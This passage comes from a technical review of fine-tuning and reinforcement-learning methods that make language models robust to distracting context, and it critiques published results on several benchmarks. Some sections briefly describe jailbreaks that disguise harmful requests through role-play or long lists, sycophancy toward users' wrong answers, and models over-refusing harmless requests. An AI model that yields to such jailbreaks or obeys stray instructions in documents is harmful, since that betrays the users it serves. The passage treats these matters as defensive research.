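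The paper also reports results for a copy trained on clean and noisy problems together. On noisy problems of familiar length, it scored 70.0%, slightly below the 73.2% scored by the copy trained on all three levels of distractor. On the harder noisy problems, both scored about 15%. Clean examples are usually included to protect performance on clean prompts, but the paper doesn't give this copy's accuracy on them. The two training sets also differ less than their descriptions suggest, because the set with all three levels already includes long problems without any distractor.

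Distractor training helps less on longer problems. Training on all three levels raised accuracy on noisy problems from 22.0% to 33.3% at 16 steps, but only from 13.7% to 15.0% at 19 steps. Without further training of the model itself, a search procedure that scored partial solutions as the model wrote them raised the accuracy of the copy trained on the hard level from 18.6% to 24.2% on the longer noisy problems.

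Fine-tuning all the weights also produced a more robust model than LoRA, which saves memory and compute by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. The gap was largest after training on problems without distractors and narrowed when the training set included them.

### Retrieved passages

Search results often include irrelevant passages, which developers can use as distractors when fine-tuning models to answer questions. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on questions with a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages. They found that just 1,000 examples were enough to make the model robust to irrelevant passages without reducing its performance on relevant ones.

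When the prompt contained a random passage, the model trained on the mixture scored 3.2 points higher on average than one trained only with the top search result. When the prompt contained the top search result, the lead was only 0.2 points. One likely reason is that the top search result often lacks the answer, which makes it a hard negative. Training only with top results would then already provide practice with hard negatives, and the mixture would mainly add practice with random text.

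On Natural Questions, the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model scored 45.7 with the top Google result, and Llama-2-70B scored at most 42.4, although the larger model had done better without retrieval. Yoran and colleagues conclude that size alone is not enough to make a model use retrieval well. But the larger model was prompted, not fine-tuned, so the comparison doesn't show how much each model would gain from the same training.

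Amiraz and colleagues asked whether the choice of hard negatives matters. For a question $q$ and an irrelevant passage $p$, the score from their abstention test is

$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{the model abstains} \mid q, p).$$

They read this probability from the first token of the abstention phrase. The model doesn't have to write a response, so scoring many passages takes little compute.

The researchers found some distracting passages through ordinary search, with or without a second model that reordered the results. They found others by modifying a search engine that represents questions and passages as vectors and returns the passages closest to the question. They subtracted the answer's vector from the question's vector, which favours passages that are about the question but not about its answer. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write passages, including some that mention a wrong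 answer only to deny it or call it uncertain.

One such passage says that many people wrongly believe the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in the film *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The prompt also included a passage with the right film, *Honeysuckle Rose*, but Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Reordered search results were the best single source of distracting passages, but another method found a more distracting passage for about 48% of questions.

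The same passages tended to distract all seven models in the study, with rank correlations between pairs of models' scores ranging from 0.47 to 0.76. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between models in which questions random text affected. Hard negatives found with one model could therefore be useful for training another, but a developer would have to search for weaknesses to random text separately in each model.

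Amiraz and colleagues trained models on only 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. Two training sets used the top search results, one as the search engine ranked them and the other after reordering. In the hard set, half of the questions had one relevant passage and the four most distracting passages, and the other half had five distracting passages and no relevant one. The table shows averages over four test sets, calculated from the paper's results.

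| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, relevant passage present | Llama-3.2-3B, none present | Llama-3.1-8B, relevant passage present | Llama-3.1-8B, none present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60.2 | 20.8 | 64.6 | 20.1 |
| Search results | 63.6 | 19.9 | 70.7 | 30.7 |
| Reordered results | 61.9 | 18.7 | 71.4 | 31.7 |
| Hard passages | 65.1 | 31.4 | 69.4 | 39.8 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 7.5% over conventional retrieval training. The smaller model had the largest gain in overall accuracy over training on unordered search results, about 7.5 percentage points on WebQuestions, another question-answering test. Most of the improvement comes from questions with no relevant passage, where the model has to answer from memory despite five misleading texts.

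Some of this gain may come from the extra practice the hard set gave the models at answering from memory, rather than from its stronger distractors. The accuracies on Natural Questions imply that roughly 70% of the questions with ordinary search results had a relevant passage, compared with 50% in the hard set. Training on a set with weaker distractors but just as many questions without a relevant passage would separate the two explanations. The gain may also partly reflect the fact that a third of the test cases came from the same selection methods as the hard training set, although the gain on questions without a relevant passage appeared in the other cases too.

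The target response in these examples is the correct answer even when no passage supports it. This suits a general assistant, but not a company's document search tool that should tell users when its files don't contain the answer. The developer of such a tool would have to replace the unsupported targets with abstentions.

### Long documents

Adding a distractor usually also makes the prompt longer and gives the model practice at a new task. A pilot study in *Generalizing From Short to Long* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates these effects better than most. The task was to find one or more random identifiers in a long text. The researchers trained four copies of a version of Llama-2-7B that accepts 64,000 tokens. One copy was trained only on general conversations from ShareGPT. The other three were also trained on 800 examples of the identifier task, each with a different version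 of the text. The first version contained only the sentences with the identifiers, the second placed those sentences inside about 1,000 tokens of essays, and the third placed them inside about 64,000 tokens of essays.

The copy trained only on general conversations did worse than the untuned base model on three of the four versions of the task as the text got longer. The copy trained on examples without essays learned the task, but its performance fell when the test included distracting text. The copy trained with 1,000 tokens of essays stayed above 90% on every version with test inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, and the copy trained with 64,000 tokens was nearly perfect. Since the last three copies were trained on the same task, the surrounding essays must explain most of the difference between them. The experiment suggests that developers can get much of the benefit from fairly short distractors,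 which take far less compute to train on.

The 800 examples would be about 1% of the training mixture if the pilot used as much ShareGPT data as the paper's later experiments. But this was an easy case. A random identifier looks nothing like an essay, and the test used the same essays as the training set, so the model could have learned to recognise them. We can't tell from this result whether so few examples would be enough for hard negatives.

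Zhu and colleagues started with a question and answer, rather than adding a distractor to a complete example as is usual. They had GPT-4o-mini write about 2,000 words of background that supports the answer and includes other details, then joined it to backgrounds written for other questions. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 1,600 such examples, along with general conversations, raised its average score on eight long-document tests from 23.4 to 38.6. Training on questions that a model wrote for existing documents gave an average of only 25.4.

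This improvement can't be attributed to the distractors alone. The questions and answers came from human-written training sets for the same eight tests, so they were probably better and more relevant than the ones a model wrote. A further comparison supports this explanation. On the model-written questions, training with the long document was no better than training on the question and answer alone, so the trained model had evidently learned very little from the document. Goyal and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary instruction data. A developer could run the same comparison before adding distractors, since there is little point in hiding evidence among irrelevant text if the model doesn't need the evidence.

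### Whether attention limits what fine-tuning can do

All of these experiments assume that a model can learn to filter its input if it gets the right examples. Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue that the attention mechanism makes this difficult for standard fine-tuning. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the practice of answering with the help of retrieved documents.)

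An attention head gives token $j$ a score when it processes token $i$. In simplified form, the score is $x_i^\top W x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors for the two tokens and $W$ is a matrix of learned weights. Fine-tuning changes $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, which adds

$$u_{ij} = x_i^\top \Delta W x_j$$

to the score. Ideally, this change would take nearly all the attention away from irrelevant tokens and leave the relative weights of the relevant ones as they were. Softmax turns a difference between scores into a ratio of weights, so the ratio between two relevant tokens $j$ and $k$ changes by a factor of $e^{u_{ij} - u_{ik}}$. To keep the weights within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their ideal values, the paper's theorem requires approximately

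$$\max_j u_{ij} - \min_j u_{ij} \lesssim \ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $j$ ranges over the relevant tokens.

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.05, so the update has to be almost the same for every relevant token. To overcome attention dilution, it may have to be several points lower for the irrelevant tokens. Liu and colleagues argue that one matrix can hardly do both. A strong push against irrelevant tokens will also disturb the balance among the relevant ones, which the model needs for reasoning.

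The theorem states a condition that the update must meet, but it doesn't prove that no update can meet it. It also treats the original balance among relevant tokens as ideal, although fine-tuning might find a better one. The paper responds that a model of limited capacity does worse when it has to filter and reason at once, which is plausible but less rigorous than the theorem. The analysis also holds the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ fixed, although fine-tuning changes them by changing the earlier layers.

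The biggest gap in the argument is that it considers a single attention head, while a real model has many. Liu and colleagues concede that one head could filter while another reasons, and call this ideal. They reply that fine-tuning can't change the existing weights enough to produce this division without making the model forget other things. That is a claim about what training does in practice, so it needs experiments rather than a proof.

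The proposed fix passes the update through a function that rises steeply near zero and then almost levels off. With a limit of 5, updates of 2 and 3 become about 4.8 and 5.0. The ratio between the weights of two relevant tokens with these updates then changes by a factor of 1.2 instead of 2.7, while tokens with negative updates still lose most of their weight.

Tests of the modified attention used five question-answering sets and gave Llama-3.1-8B the relevant documents mixed with three distracting ones. With the question placed before the documents, the untuned model averaged 52.3%. Standard LoRA training raised this to 72.4%, and LoRA with the modified attention raised it to 74.7%. Standard fine-tuning of all the weights reached 74.6%, almost the same as modified LoRA, and adding the modification raised this to 76.4%. The modification helped consistently, but standard LoRA produced about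 nine tenths of the improvement that modified LoRA did. These results don't support the abstract's claim that standard fine-tuning is often ineffective.

Standard fine-tuning with LoRA raised accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 53.7% to 95.3%, but this doesn't show that the model learned to filter out distracting documents. Much of the gain probably came from learning how the dataset's questions and answers work. Measuring filtering would require testing the same models without the distracting documents, or training a copy on the relevant documents alone. The best support for the researchers' argument comes from ASQA, which requires long answers. LoRA barely changed accuracy there (42.0% to 42.3%), while the modified version reached 47.2%.

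Placing the question first raised the untuned Llama model's average by about 4 points, but the gain was less than 1 point after LoRA training. Tokens draw only on earlier text, so the model processes a document placed before the question without any information about what is relevant. Part of what looks like weak filtering may therefore come from the order of the prompt, which a developer can change without any training.

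### Stronger models

Elaborate methods of choosing distractors may become less useful as models improve. Liu and colleagues report that *Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that some specially designed fine-tuning methods help less in modern models. The paper compared several ways of selecting documents and several forms of adversarial training across models of different sizes. The gains from complex methods shrank sharply as the models got stronger, and strong models generalised well even after training with randomly chosen documents.

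The results from Amiraz and colleagues fit this pattern, although two models are too few to establish a trend. Hard passages raised overall accuracy by an average of 4.9 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with the better of the two ordinary training sets. On PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known subjects, the larger model did slightly worse with hard passages than with reordered search results, but the difference was not statistically significant.

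Strong models may still need some distractor training, even if complex training methods bring diminishing returns. Ding and colleagues compared complex methods with simpler ones that also put irrelevant documents in the prompt. In GSM-DC and the pilot study with essays, the large gains came from including distractors at all. Strong models still fail on some hard negatives, as Gemini-2.5-Pro did on NoisyBench. SFT may not fix such failures, since fine-tuning on NoisyInstruct, a training set built by the NoisyBench team, did not.

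### New kinds of distractor

A model can do well on the distractors it trained with and still fail on others. Jia and Liang showed this in 2017, in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, with networks much smaller than today's language models. They took questions from SQuAD and ended each passage with an added sentence that resembled the question but was about something else. For example, for a question about a quarterback in one Super Bowl, the added sentence named a different quarterback in an invented "Champ Bowl".

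They then retrained one of the networks on passages with added sentences of this type. Its score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, rose from about 35 to 70 on such passages, nearly as high as on the original passages. Next they moved the added sentence to the beginning and used different fake answers. The retrained network scored about 39, only 5 points better than the same network trained without added sentences. Retraining had apparently taught it to ignore the last sentence and reject the familiar fake answers, without making it much better at judging relevance.

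As with the two rules for word problems, nothing in the training examples favoured the intended rule. Distractor training removes one shortcut, but it can introduce another if the distractors have something in common besides being irrelevant.

More recent studies have found some transfer, but mostly of other kinds. The models that Amiraz and colleagues trained on Natural Questions also improved on three other question collections, but the distracting passages were found in the same ways. Training with 1,000 tokens of essays as distractors still worked at 32,000 tokens, but the essays were the same. In GSM-DC, the harder problems had more steps, but the distractors came from the same program and sentence templates. None of these tests changed both the position and the content of the distractors, as Jia and Liang did.

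Transfer between kinds of distractor may be only partial. Rejecting a page of invented words takes much less understanding than rejecting the birth date of Lincoln's son, and in GPT-5.4, the questions affected by 10 tokens of invented words were mostly not the ones affected by 10,000. But today's models start with far more knowledge of language than Jia and Liang's network had, so they may need less help to learn the intended rule. A developer can find out by leaving one kind of distractor out of training and testing on it. The mixture of light, medium and hard distractors in GSM-DC doesn't answer this question because it varied only their number.

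### Neglecting relevant context

Training that rewards a model only for keeping its answer unchanged when distractors are added would push it toward ignoring everything except the question. Such a model would be perfectly robust to distractors but useless for reading documents, and the usual robustness tests would not reveal the problem.

The hard passages in the experiments by Amiraz and colleagues seem to have had a mild effect of this sort. When a relevant passage was present, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on hard passages averaged 69.4% accuracy, versus 71.4% for the one trained on reordered search results. The loss was largest on PopQA, where accuracy fell from 75.1% to 71.2%. Half of the hard training examples had no useful passage, so the model may have learned to rely on its memory a little too often. The smaller model did not have this loss.

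Knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT) is meant to prevent this by training a model on both context it should use and context it should ignore. Li, Rawat and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*. They gave the model questions with several kinds of context and set the target answer according to the kind of context. The example in the table is the capital of France.

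| Context | Example | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | A passage in which the capital is Paris | The answer in the passage (Paris) |
| Counterfactual | The same passage, edited so that the capital is Lyon | The answer in the edited passage (Lyon) |
| Irrelevant | A passage about Japanese railways | The answer the model gave before fine-tuning |
| None | No passage | The answer the model gave before fine-tuning |

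Each shortcut fails on at least one row. A model that always answers from memory outputs Paris when the target is Lyon, and a model that always takes its answer from the passage outputs something from the text about railways. When the passage is relevant and the model has already memorized the correct answer, both shortcuts produce that answer, which is why the counterfactual examples matter. Li, Rawat and colleagues found that the method made T5 and PaLM, two older families of Google models, more responsive to relevant context and more robust to irrelevant context, neither of which larger size alone had achieved.

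When the context is irrelevant, KAFT trains the model to give its own earlier answer, even if that answer is wrong. This is meant to keep the context from changing the answer, and it avoids training the model to state facts it doesn't know. Amiraz and colleagues instead trained on the correct answer, which may teach the model some new facts but can also encourage guessing.

Counterfactual examples train a model to accept any claim in a relevant passage, even a false one. Goyal and colleagues also found that adding counterfactual examples to Alpaca lowered accuracy on a reading test with correct passages. A developer therefore has to decide how far the model should trust its documents before using such examples. A legal assistant that reads a contract should follow the contract even when its terms are unusual, while a model that reads random web pages should be more sceptical.

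### A test for both errors

You can't tell from a single accuracy score whether a model is easily distracted or neglects its documents. A better test would use pairs of passages, each of which is the evidence for one question and a distractor for another. One passage might give the birth year of an invented engineer, and the other the birth year of her daughter. The model gets both passages in each of two prompts, and has to give the mother's birth year in one and the daughter's in the other. Because the people are invented, it can't answer from memory. A model that has learned to discard one type of passage will fail one of the two questions.

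We can tell from a wrong answer which error the model made. The distractor has misled the model if it gives the other person's birth year, while the model has neglected the evidence if it says that the year is missing or makes one up. Let $D$ and $N$ be the respective rates of these errors, so that accuracy is $1 - D - N$. If distractor training changed a model's error rates from $D = 12\%$ and $N = 3\%$ to $D = 3\%$ and $N = 12\%$, its accuracy would remain 85%, even though most of its errors would now come from neglecting the evidence.

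Each question also needs a prompt with only the relevant passage, to measure how often the model fails without a distractor. It needs another with only the distractor, where the correct response is that the year is not given. Prompts with both passages should present them in each order. Some pairs should use a kind of distractor absent from training, such as a passage that mentions the wrong year only to deny it.

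Researchers could then train two copies of a model on the same questions and responses, one with distractors and one without, and compare them. If $D$ falls even for the new kind of distractor while $N$ stays low, the training has improved the model's judgement of relevance. If $D$ falls only for the familiar kinds, the model has probably learned their surface features, as Jia and Liang's network did. If $N$ rises by as much as $D$ falls, the training has only replaced one kind of error with the other.

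## Preference learning and reinforcement learning with distractors

Preference learning and reinforcement learning can both train a model to ignore distractors, provided that the distractors in a prompt mislead it in some responses but not in others. In two experiments from 2026, reinforcement learning made models better at handling irrelevant text, while SFT on the same data made them worse in most settings where researchers tried it. The ranking of methods changes with the task, the model and the training data, so these results don't make reinforcement learning the better method in general.

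### Pairs from clean and noisy prompts

A developer can make suitable DPO pairs without human raters by giving a model the same request twice. For the lamp order, the clean prompt leaves out what the sister paid for delivery, and the model answers 65 dollars. With the sister's 12 dollars in the prompt, it answers 72. The developer takes the first response as the chosen one and the second as the rejected one, and trains on both with the noisy prompt. If training has multiplied the probability of the first response to that prompt by $u$ and that of the second by $v$, the DPO loss for the pair is

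$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log (u/v)\big).$$

Before training, $u$ and $v$ are both 1 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, and training doubles the probability of the correct response, which reaches 65, and halves the probability of the incorrect one, which reaches 72. Then $u/v$ is 4, and the loss falls to 0.41. The loss would fall just as far if the correct response became half as likely and the incorrect one an eighth as likely. Because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio $u/v$, a developer should also check how often the trained model gives the right answer.

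As with any preference pair, this works only if the distractor misled the model. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, built DPO pairs this way from prompts that contained either a user's wrong opinion or a jailbreak. For the jailbreaks, they kept only requests that the model refused without the jailbreak but answered with it. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

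### What a group of attempts teaches

GRPO gets its contrast from the model's own attempts at the noisy prompt. Its usual form takes the advantage used for Olmo 3 and divides it by the standard deviation $s$ of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the group's average. Eight correct attempts out of eight still teach nothing. If a distractor makes three of the eight fail, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29.

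Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to distractors that only occasionally cause an error. If one attempt in eight fails, the wrong attempt has an advantage of −2.65 and each correct one has +0.38. The absolute values of these advantages sum to about two thirds of the total for a prompt on which half the attempts fail. In Olmo 3's version, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the figure is 44%.

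Training applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. GRPO maximises the average, over tokens and attempts, of

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, a token in a successful attempt gets no further push once it is 20% more likely than when the model wrote it.

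An outcome reward can reinforce a misreading that happens to produce the right answer, because the advantage applies to the whole attempt. Suppose a prompt contains a passage about Abraham Lincoln, born in 1809, and another about his son Robert, born in 1843, and asks whether Abraham Lincoln was born before 1850. A model that takes the date from the wrong passage still answers yes and gets the full reward. If another attempt in the group answers no, the attempt with the misreading has a positive advantage, and training reinforces the misreading.

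### NoisyInstruct and a reward for citing the useful passage

Lee and colleagues, who built NoisyBench, also built a training set called NoisyInstruct. They started with questions and answers from the data NVIDIA had collected for post-training its own models. These cover maths, coding, science, conversation, safety and several languages. A model then wrote a hint for each question, in the style of an encyclopedia article, giving background that helps to solve the problem but doesn't contain the answer. The distractors are random documents, random chats and hard negatives. Each training example contains a question alone, with a hint, with a distractor, or with both.

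The researchers trained three models with SFT and with GRPO. In SFT, the target response contained the answer and the reference information that helps to reach it. For GRPO, they compared an outcome reward, which checked the final answer and the format, with a version that added a Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). To earn RARE, the model had to copy or paraphrase the useful information in a marked part of its reasoning. A judging model scored that part 1 if it matched the reference information and 0 if it didn't.

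In the Lincoln example, three attempts might all answer yes, with one citing the father's birth date and two citing the son's. All three get the same outcome reward, so training on that reward alone changes nothing. If RARE counts as much as the outcome, the rewards are 2, 1 and 1, and the advantages are about +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so training favours the attempt that used the right passage.

The table shows the harmonic mean of each model's scores on the eleven NoisyBench tasks.

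| Model | Distractor | Untrained | SFT | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Random chats | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negatives | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random documents | 11.6 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random chats | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
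| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random documents | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random chats | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard negatives | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the value in the last column of the paper's table is 55.5, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is 44.7. The improvement over the untrained model is therefore about 25%, less than half the reported 55.4%. In the abstract of the ICLR version, Lee and colleagues repeat that RARE makes models much more resilient, but they give no figure.

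Even the corrected average depends heavily on one task, the logical reasoning test BBEH-Mini. With random documents as distractors, Qwen3-4B scored 33.4 on this test after training with RARE and 15.9 after training with the outcome reward alone. After the same RARE training, it scored only about 22 with random chats or hard negatives as distractors. Without BBEH-Mini, the averages with random documents are 46.2 with RARE and 44.4 without it, so the gap shrinks from 6.5 points to less than 2.

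RARE still gave a better average than the outcome reward alone in all nine comparisons. The largest model gained the least, improving on its untrained score by 1.1 to 2.8 points. The paper's table has no confidence intervals, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

The untrained models' scores also differ between the benchmark and the training experiments, although the paper's appendix lists the same two Qwen models for both. With random documents, Qwen3-4B scored 45.2 in the benchmark and 35.7 in the training experiments, and its scores on the 2025 AIME were 60.0 and 18.7, respectively. The researchers may have used a different version of the model or different settings. Comparisons within the training table can still be fair, but the best average after training, 44.7, is no higher than the untrained model's 45.2 in the benchmark.

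Training with RARE also raised scores on clean prompts, so some of the gain on noisy prompts may come from a general improvement. The model's reasoning during training provides more direct evidence of better filtering. With RARE, the share of attempts in which a distractor confused the reasoning fell steadily, and the rewards for correct answers rose higher than in the run without it.

### What RARE needs

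RARE can work only if somebody knows which passage is useful. In NoisyInstruct the researchers know because they had a model write the hint. A log of real searches has no such label, so a developer would have to add it by hand or trust another model to do so. Two of NoisyInstruct's four example forms have no hint, so there is nothing to compare a citation with. NoisyBench's AIME problems also lack a hint, since the question contains everything the solver needs and the only added text is a distractor.

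A model can also cite the right passage without using it. It could copy the sentence about Abraham Lincoln into the marked part of its reasoning and then take the date from the passage about his son. The outcome reward would penalize this if it led to a wrong answer, but not on the yes-or-no question, where the wrong date can still give the right answer.

Some of RARE's advantage may come simply from getting a training signal from more prompts. Lee and colleagues sampled only three attempts per prompt. If a distractor misleads a model 20% of the time, all three attempts get the same outcome reward in 52% of groups, and those groups provide no training signal. With eight attempts, the figure would be 17%. RARE's second reward gives the attempts another way to differ. Repeating the outcome-reward run with larger groups would show how much of RARE's advantage this explains.

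The choice of judge also matters because its judgments determine both rewards. The judge is gpt-oss-20b according to the main text but the larger gpt-oss-120b according to the appendix.

### Why SFT failed on NoisyInstruct

SFT lowered the average in eight of the nine settings. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples destroys abilities a model already had, and they write that SFT weakened the models' existing resistance to noise. SFT with distractors helped a great deal in the experiments with arithmetic problems and retrieved passages, but those experiments tested models on the same kind of task they had trained on. Here, the models trained on NoisyInstruct, which is a broad mixture, and were tested on NoisyBench, which consists of other tasks.

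Forgetting is a plausible explanation, but the reported results don't establish it. The training table has no scores on clean prompts, so we can't tell whether SFT made the models easier to distract or just worse overall. Training a copy of each model on the same examples without the distractors would help separate these possibilities. If its scores fell as much, the distractors in the training data would have had little to do with the failure.

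For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the harmonic mean again exaggerates the damage. SFT with random documents lowered its harmonic mean from 11.6 to 8.9, mostly because its score on the shop task fell from 1.7 to 1.1. But its score on BBQ rose from 52.6 to 74.0, and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 17.4 to 37.8, so the model hadn't simply forgotten what it knew. The arithmetic mean of the eleven scores rose from 36.2 to 41.3. The losses for the two Qwen models are harder to dismiss because they extend to almost every task.

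Other differences in training could also explain the result. The learning rate was ten times as high for SFT as for GRPO, so a lower rate might have done less harm. The SFT responses came from a dataset made for NVIDIA's models, while GRPO trains a model on its own responses. Training on responses from another source can make a model worse even when they are correct, and a model that has learned to reason at length may do so less often afterward.

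Input length could also matter. Lee and colleagues truncated SFT examples at 8,192 tokens and limited GRPO prompts to 4,096, but most distractors in NoisyBench are longer than 12,000. Both methods therefore had to generalize to longer inputs. GRPO evidently generalized better, though the experiment doesn't show why.

### Training a model to leave stray instructions alone

Su and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B for three passes on 2,000 examples containing instruction-like residue, the kind of distractor that their benchmark DistractionIF measures. They generated the examples with the same procedure they had used for the benchmark. In every example, the task and the document are in the same message, and the document contains three misleading remarks.

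The reward is the share of the five criteria that a response meets. In the incident report, for example, a response that lists the right names, places and times in the right format but keeps its lines to fifteen characters gets 0.8, although it would fail under the benchmark's own scoring. Partial credit is useful in training because a model may at first obey at least one remark in every attempt. A strict reward would then be 0 for the whole group, and GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from. With partial credit, if four of eight attempts obey one remark and the others obey two, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.6 and the advantages are +1 and −1.

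Partial credit could also encourage empty responses, since an empty response obeys none of the remarks and so already earns 0.6. The results suggest that this didn't happen, because a response has to complete the task to pass the benchmark. The table shows the scores before and after training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Task and document in one message | 54.0 | 66.0 |
| Document first, task in a later message | 63.4 | 66.3 |
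| Task in the system prompt | 60.0 | 75.5 |
| IFBench | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| IFEval | 82.1 | 83.0 |

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 15.5%, which is the gain in percentage points when the task is in the system prompt. The relative improvement is about 26%. The model had trained only with the task and document together, so some of what it learned transferred to other layouts. The gain was only 2.9 points when the document came in an earlier message.

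The remarks in the benchmark were less novel, because they come from the same pool of just over 40 kinds as those in the training set. The training set has 2,000 documents with three remarks each, so each kind appeared about 150 times on average. The model may have learned to ignore comments about line length and numbered lists without getting better at telling who a comment is addressed to. Su and colleagues could test this by keeping some kinds of remark out of the training set.

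They also measured the model's average perplexity, which fell from 4.00 to 3.95 on the correct responses and rose from 5.80 to 5.96 on the bad ones. This raised the ratio between them from 1.45 to 1.51, a small increase given that the smallest Qwen3 model's ratio was 2.24. Other models wrote all of these responses, so the ratio is weak evidence of how often Qwen3-8B would produce a bad response itself. The pass rates are better evidence of the improvement.

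IFBench and IFEval test whether a model obeys explicit requirements in the user's own request, such as a word limit. Both scores rose slightly, so the training doesn't seem to have made the model less obedient in general. But neither test includes cases in which the user wants the model to follow instructions in a document. A model that has learned to treat every command in a document as noise will fail when someone pastes a style guide and asks for a letter that follows it.

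The experiment did not compare GRPO with SFT or include a GRPO run on documents without remarks. Some of the gain may come from practice at the benchmark's thirteen task types, such as translation and converting text to JSON. Still, 2,000 examples were enough to clearly improve a model that already followed ordinary instructions well.

### Consistency training

If a model answers a clean prompt well, its answer can serve as the training target for a noisy version of that prompt. Irpan and colleagues call this consistency training and compare two forms of it. In one, which other researchers had introduced earlier, the model responds to the clean prompt and is then trained with ordinary SFT to give the same response to the noisy one.

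The other form works on the model's activations, the vectors it computes for each token in each layer. It trains the model to process the altered prompt as it processed the clean one by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(t,l)\in S}\big\|h_{t,l}(x,c) - h^{0}_{t,l}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $x$ is the clean prompt, $c$ is the added text, $h_{t,l}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$, and $h^0$ is the corresponding vector in a frozen copy of the original model. The set $S$ covers all the layers but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on every position was unstable. A distractor placed before the question leaves the whole question in $S$. If the distractor comes last, almost nothing is left to compare.

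Irpan and colleagues tested the idea without any training by replacing the activations for the altered prompt with those for the clean one. This raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, resisted a user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%, which suggested that the idea could work. Training the model to produce similar activations itself, without the replacement, raised the rate from 49% to 64%.

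In some of the altered prompts, the user says they prefer a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The others disguise a harmful request, for example by asking the model to play a role or by hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones. The user's opinion is a distractor under the deletion test, but it is short and has a recognisable form. The experiments didn't include retrieved documents, long conversations or hard negatives.

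Training on responses and training on activations both made Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt the user's wrong answer, by similar amounts. The two methods differed more on jailbreaks. An average of 5.7% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded after training on responses, compared with 38.1% after training on activations. However, the model trained on responses answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, while the one trained on activations answered 88.3%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests would reduce these refusals, but they didn't test this.

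In the experiments with user opinions, models trained with SFT on responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, almost always did worse than models trained on their own responses, both at resisting the opinions and at answering ordinary questions. Results were mixed in the jailbreak experiments, where the older responses came from the previous generation of the same model family. Together, these results are some evidence that borrowed responses contributed to the failure of SFT on NoisyInstruct, although the tasks were very different.

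Consistency training on distractors would need no reference answers, which helps with open-ended requests that a checker can't score. KAFT does something similar when it uses a model's earlier answer as the target for an irrelevant passage. The developer still has to check that the added text is irrelevant. If the model's response to the clean prompt is wrong, training makes it give that wrong response more consistently. Irpan and colleagues filtered their jailbreak data for this reason, and warn that a model could learn to ignore too much.

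### Why the ranking of methods changes

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) compares GRPO, SFT and DPO from the same starting checkpoint. To test whether a model follows a passage that contradicts its memory, Gupta and Gupta collected facts that each model could recall without context, then supplied passages with different answers. The score is the share of answers that match the passage, among those that match either the passage or the recalled fact.

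The table shows how training changed this score for Qwen2.5-1.5B on CounterFact, a test set of altered facts. Each figure is an average over four training runs. The untrained model scored 55.8%.

| Training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GRPO, rewarded for correct answers | +0.6 |
| GRPO, with a prompt that stresses the evidence | +1.7 |
| SFT on a mixture like KAFT's | +4.7 |
| SFT mostly on passages that contradict memory | +6.3 |
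| DPO on pairs that favour the passage's answer | +9.2 |

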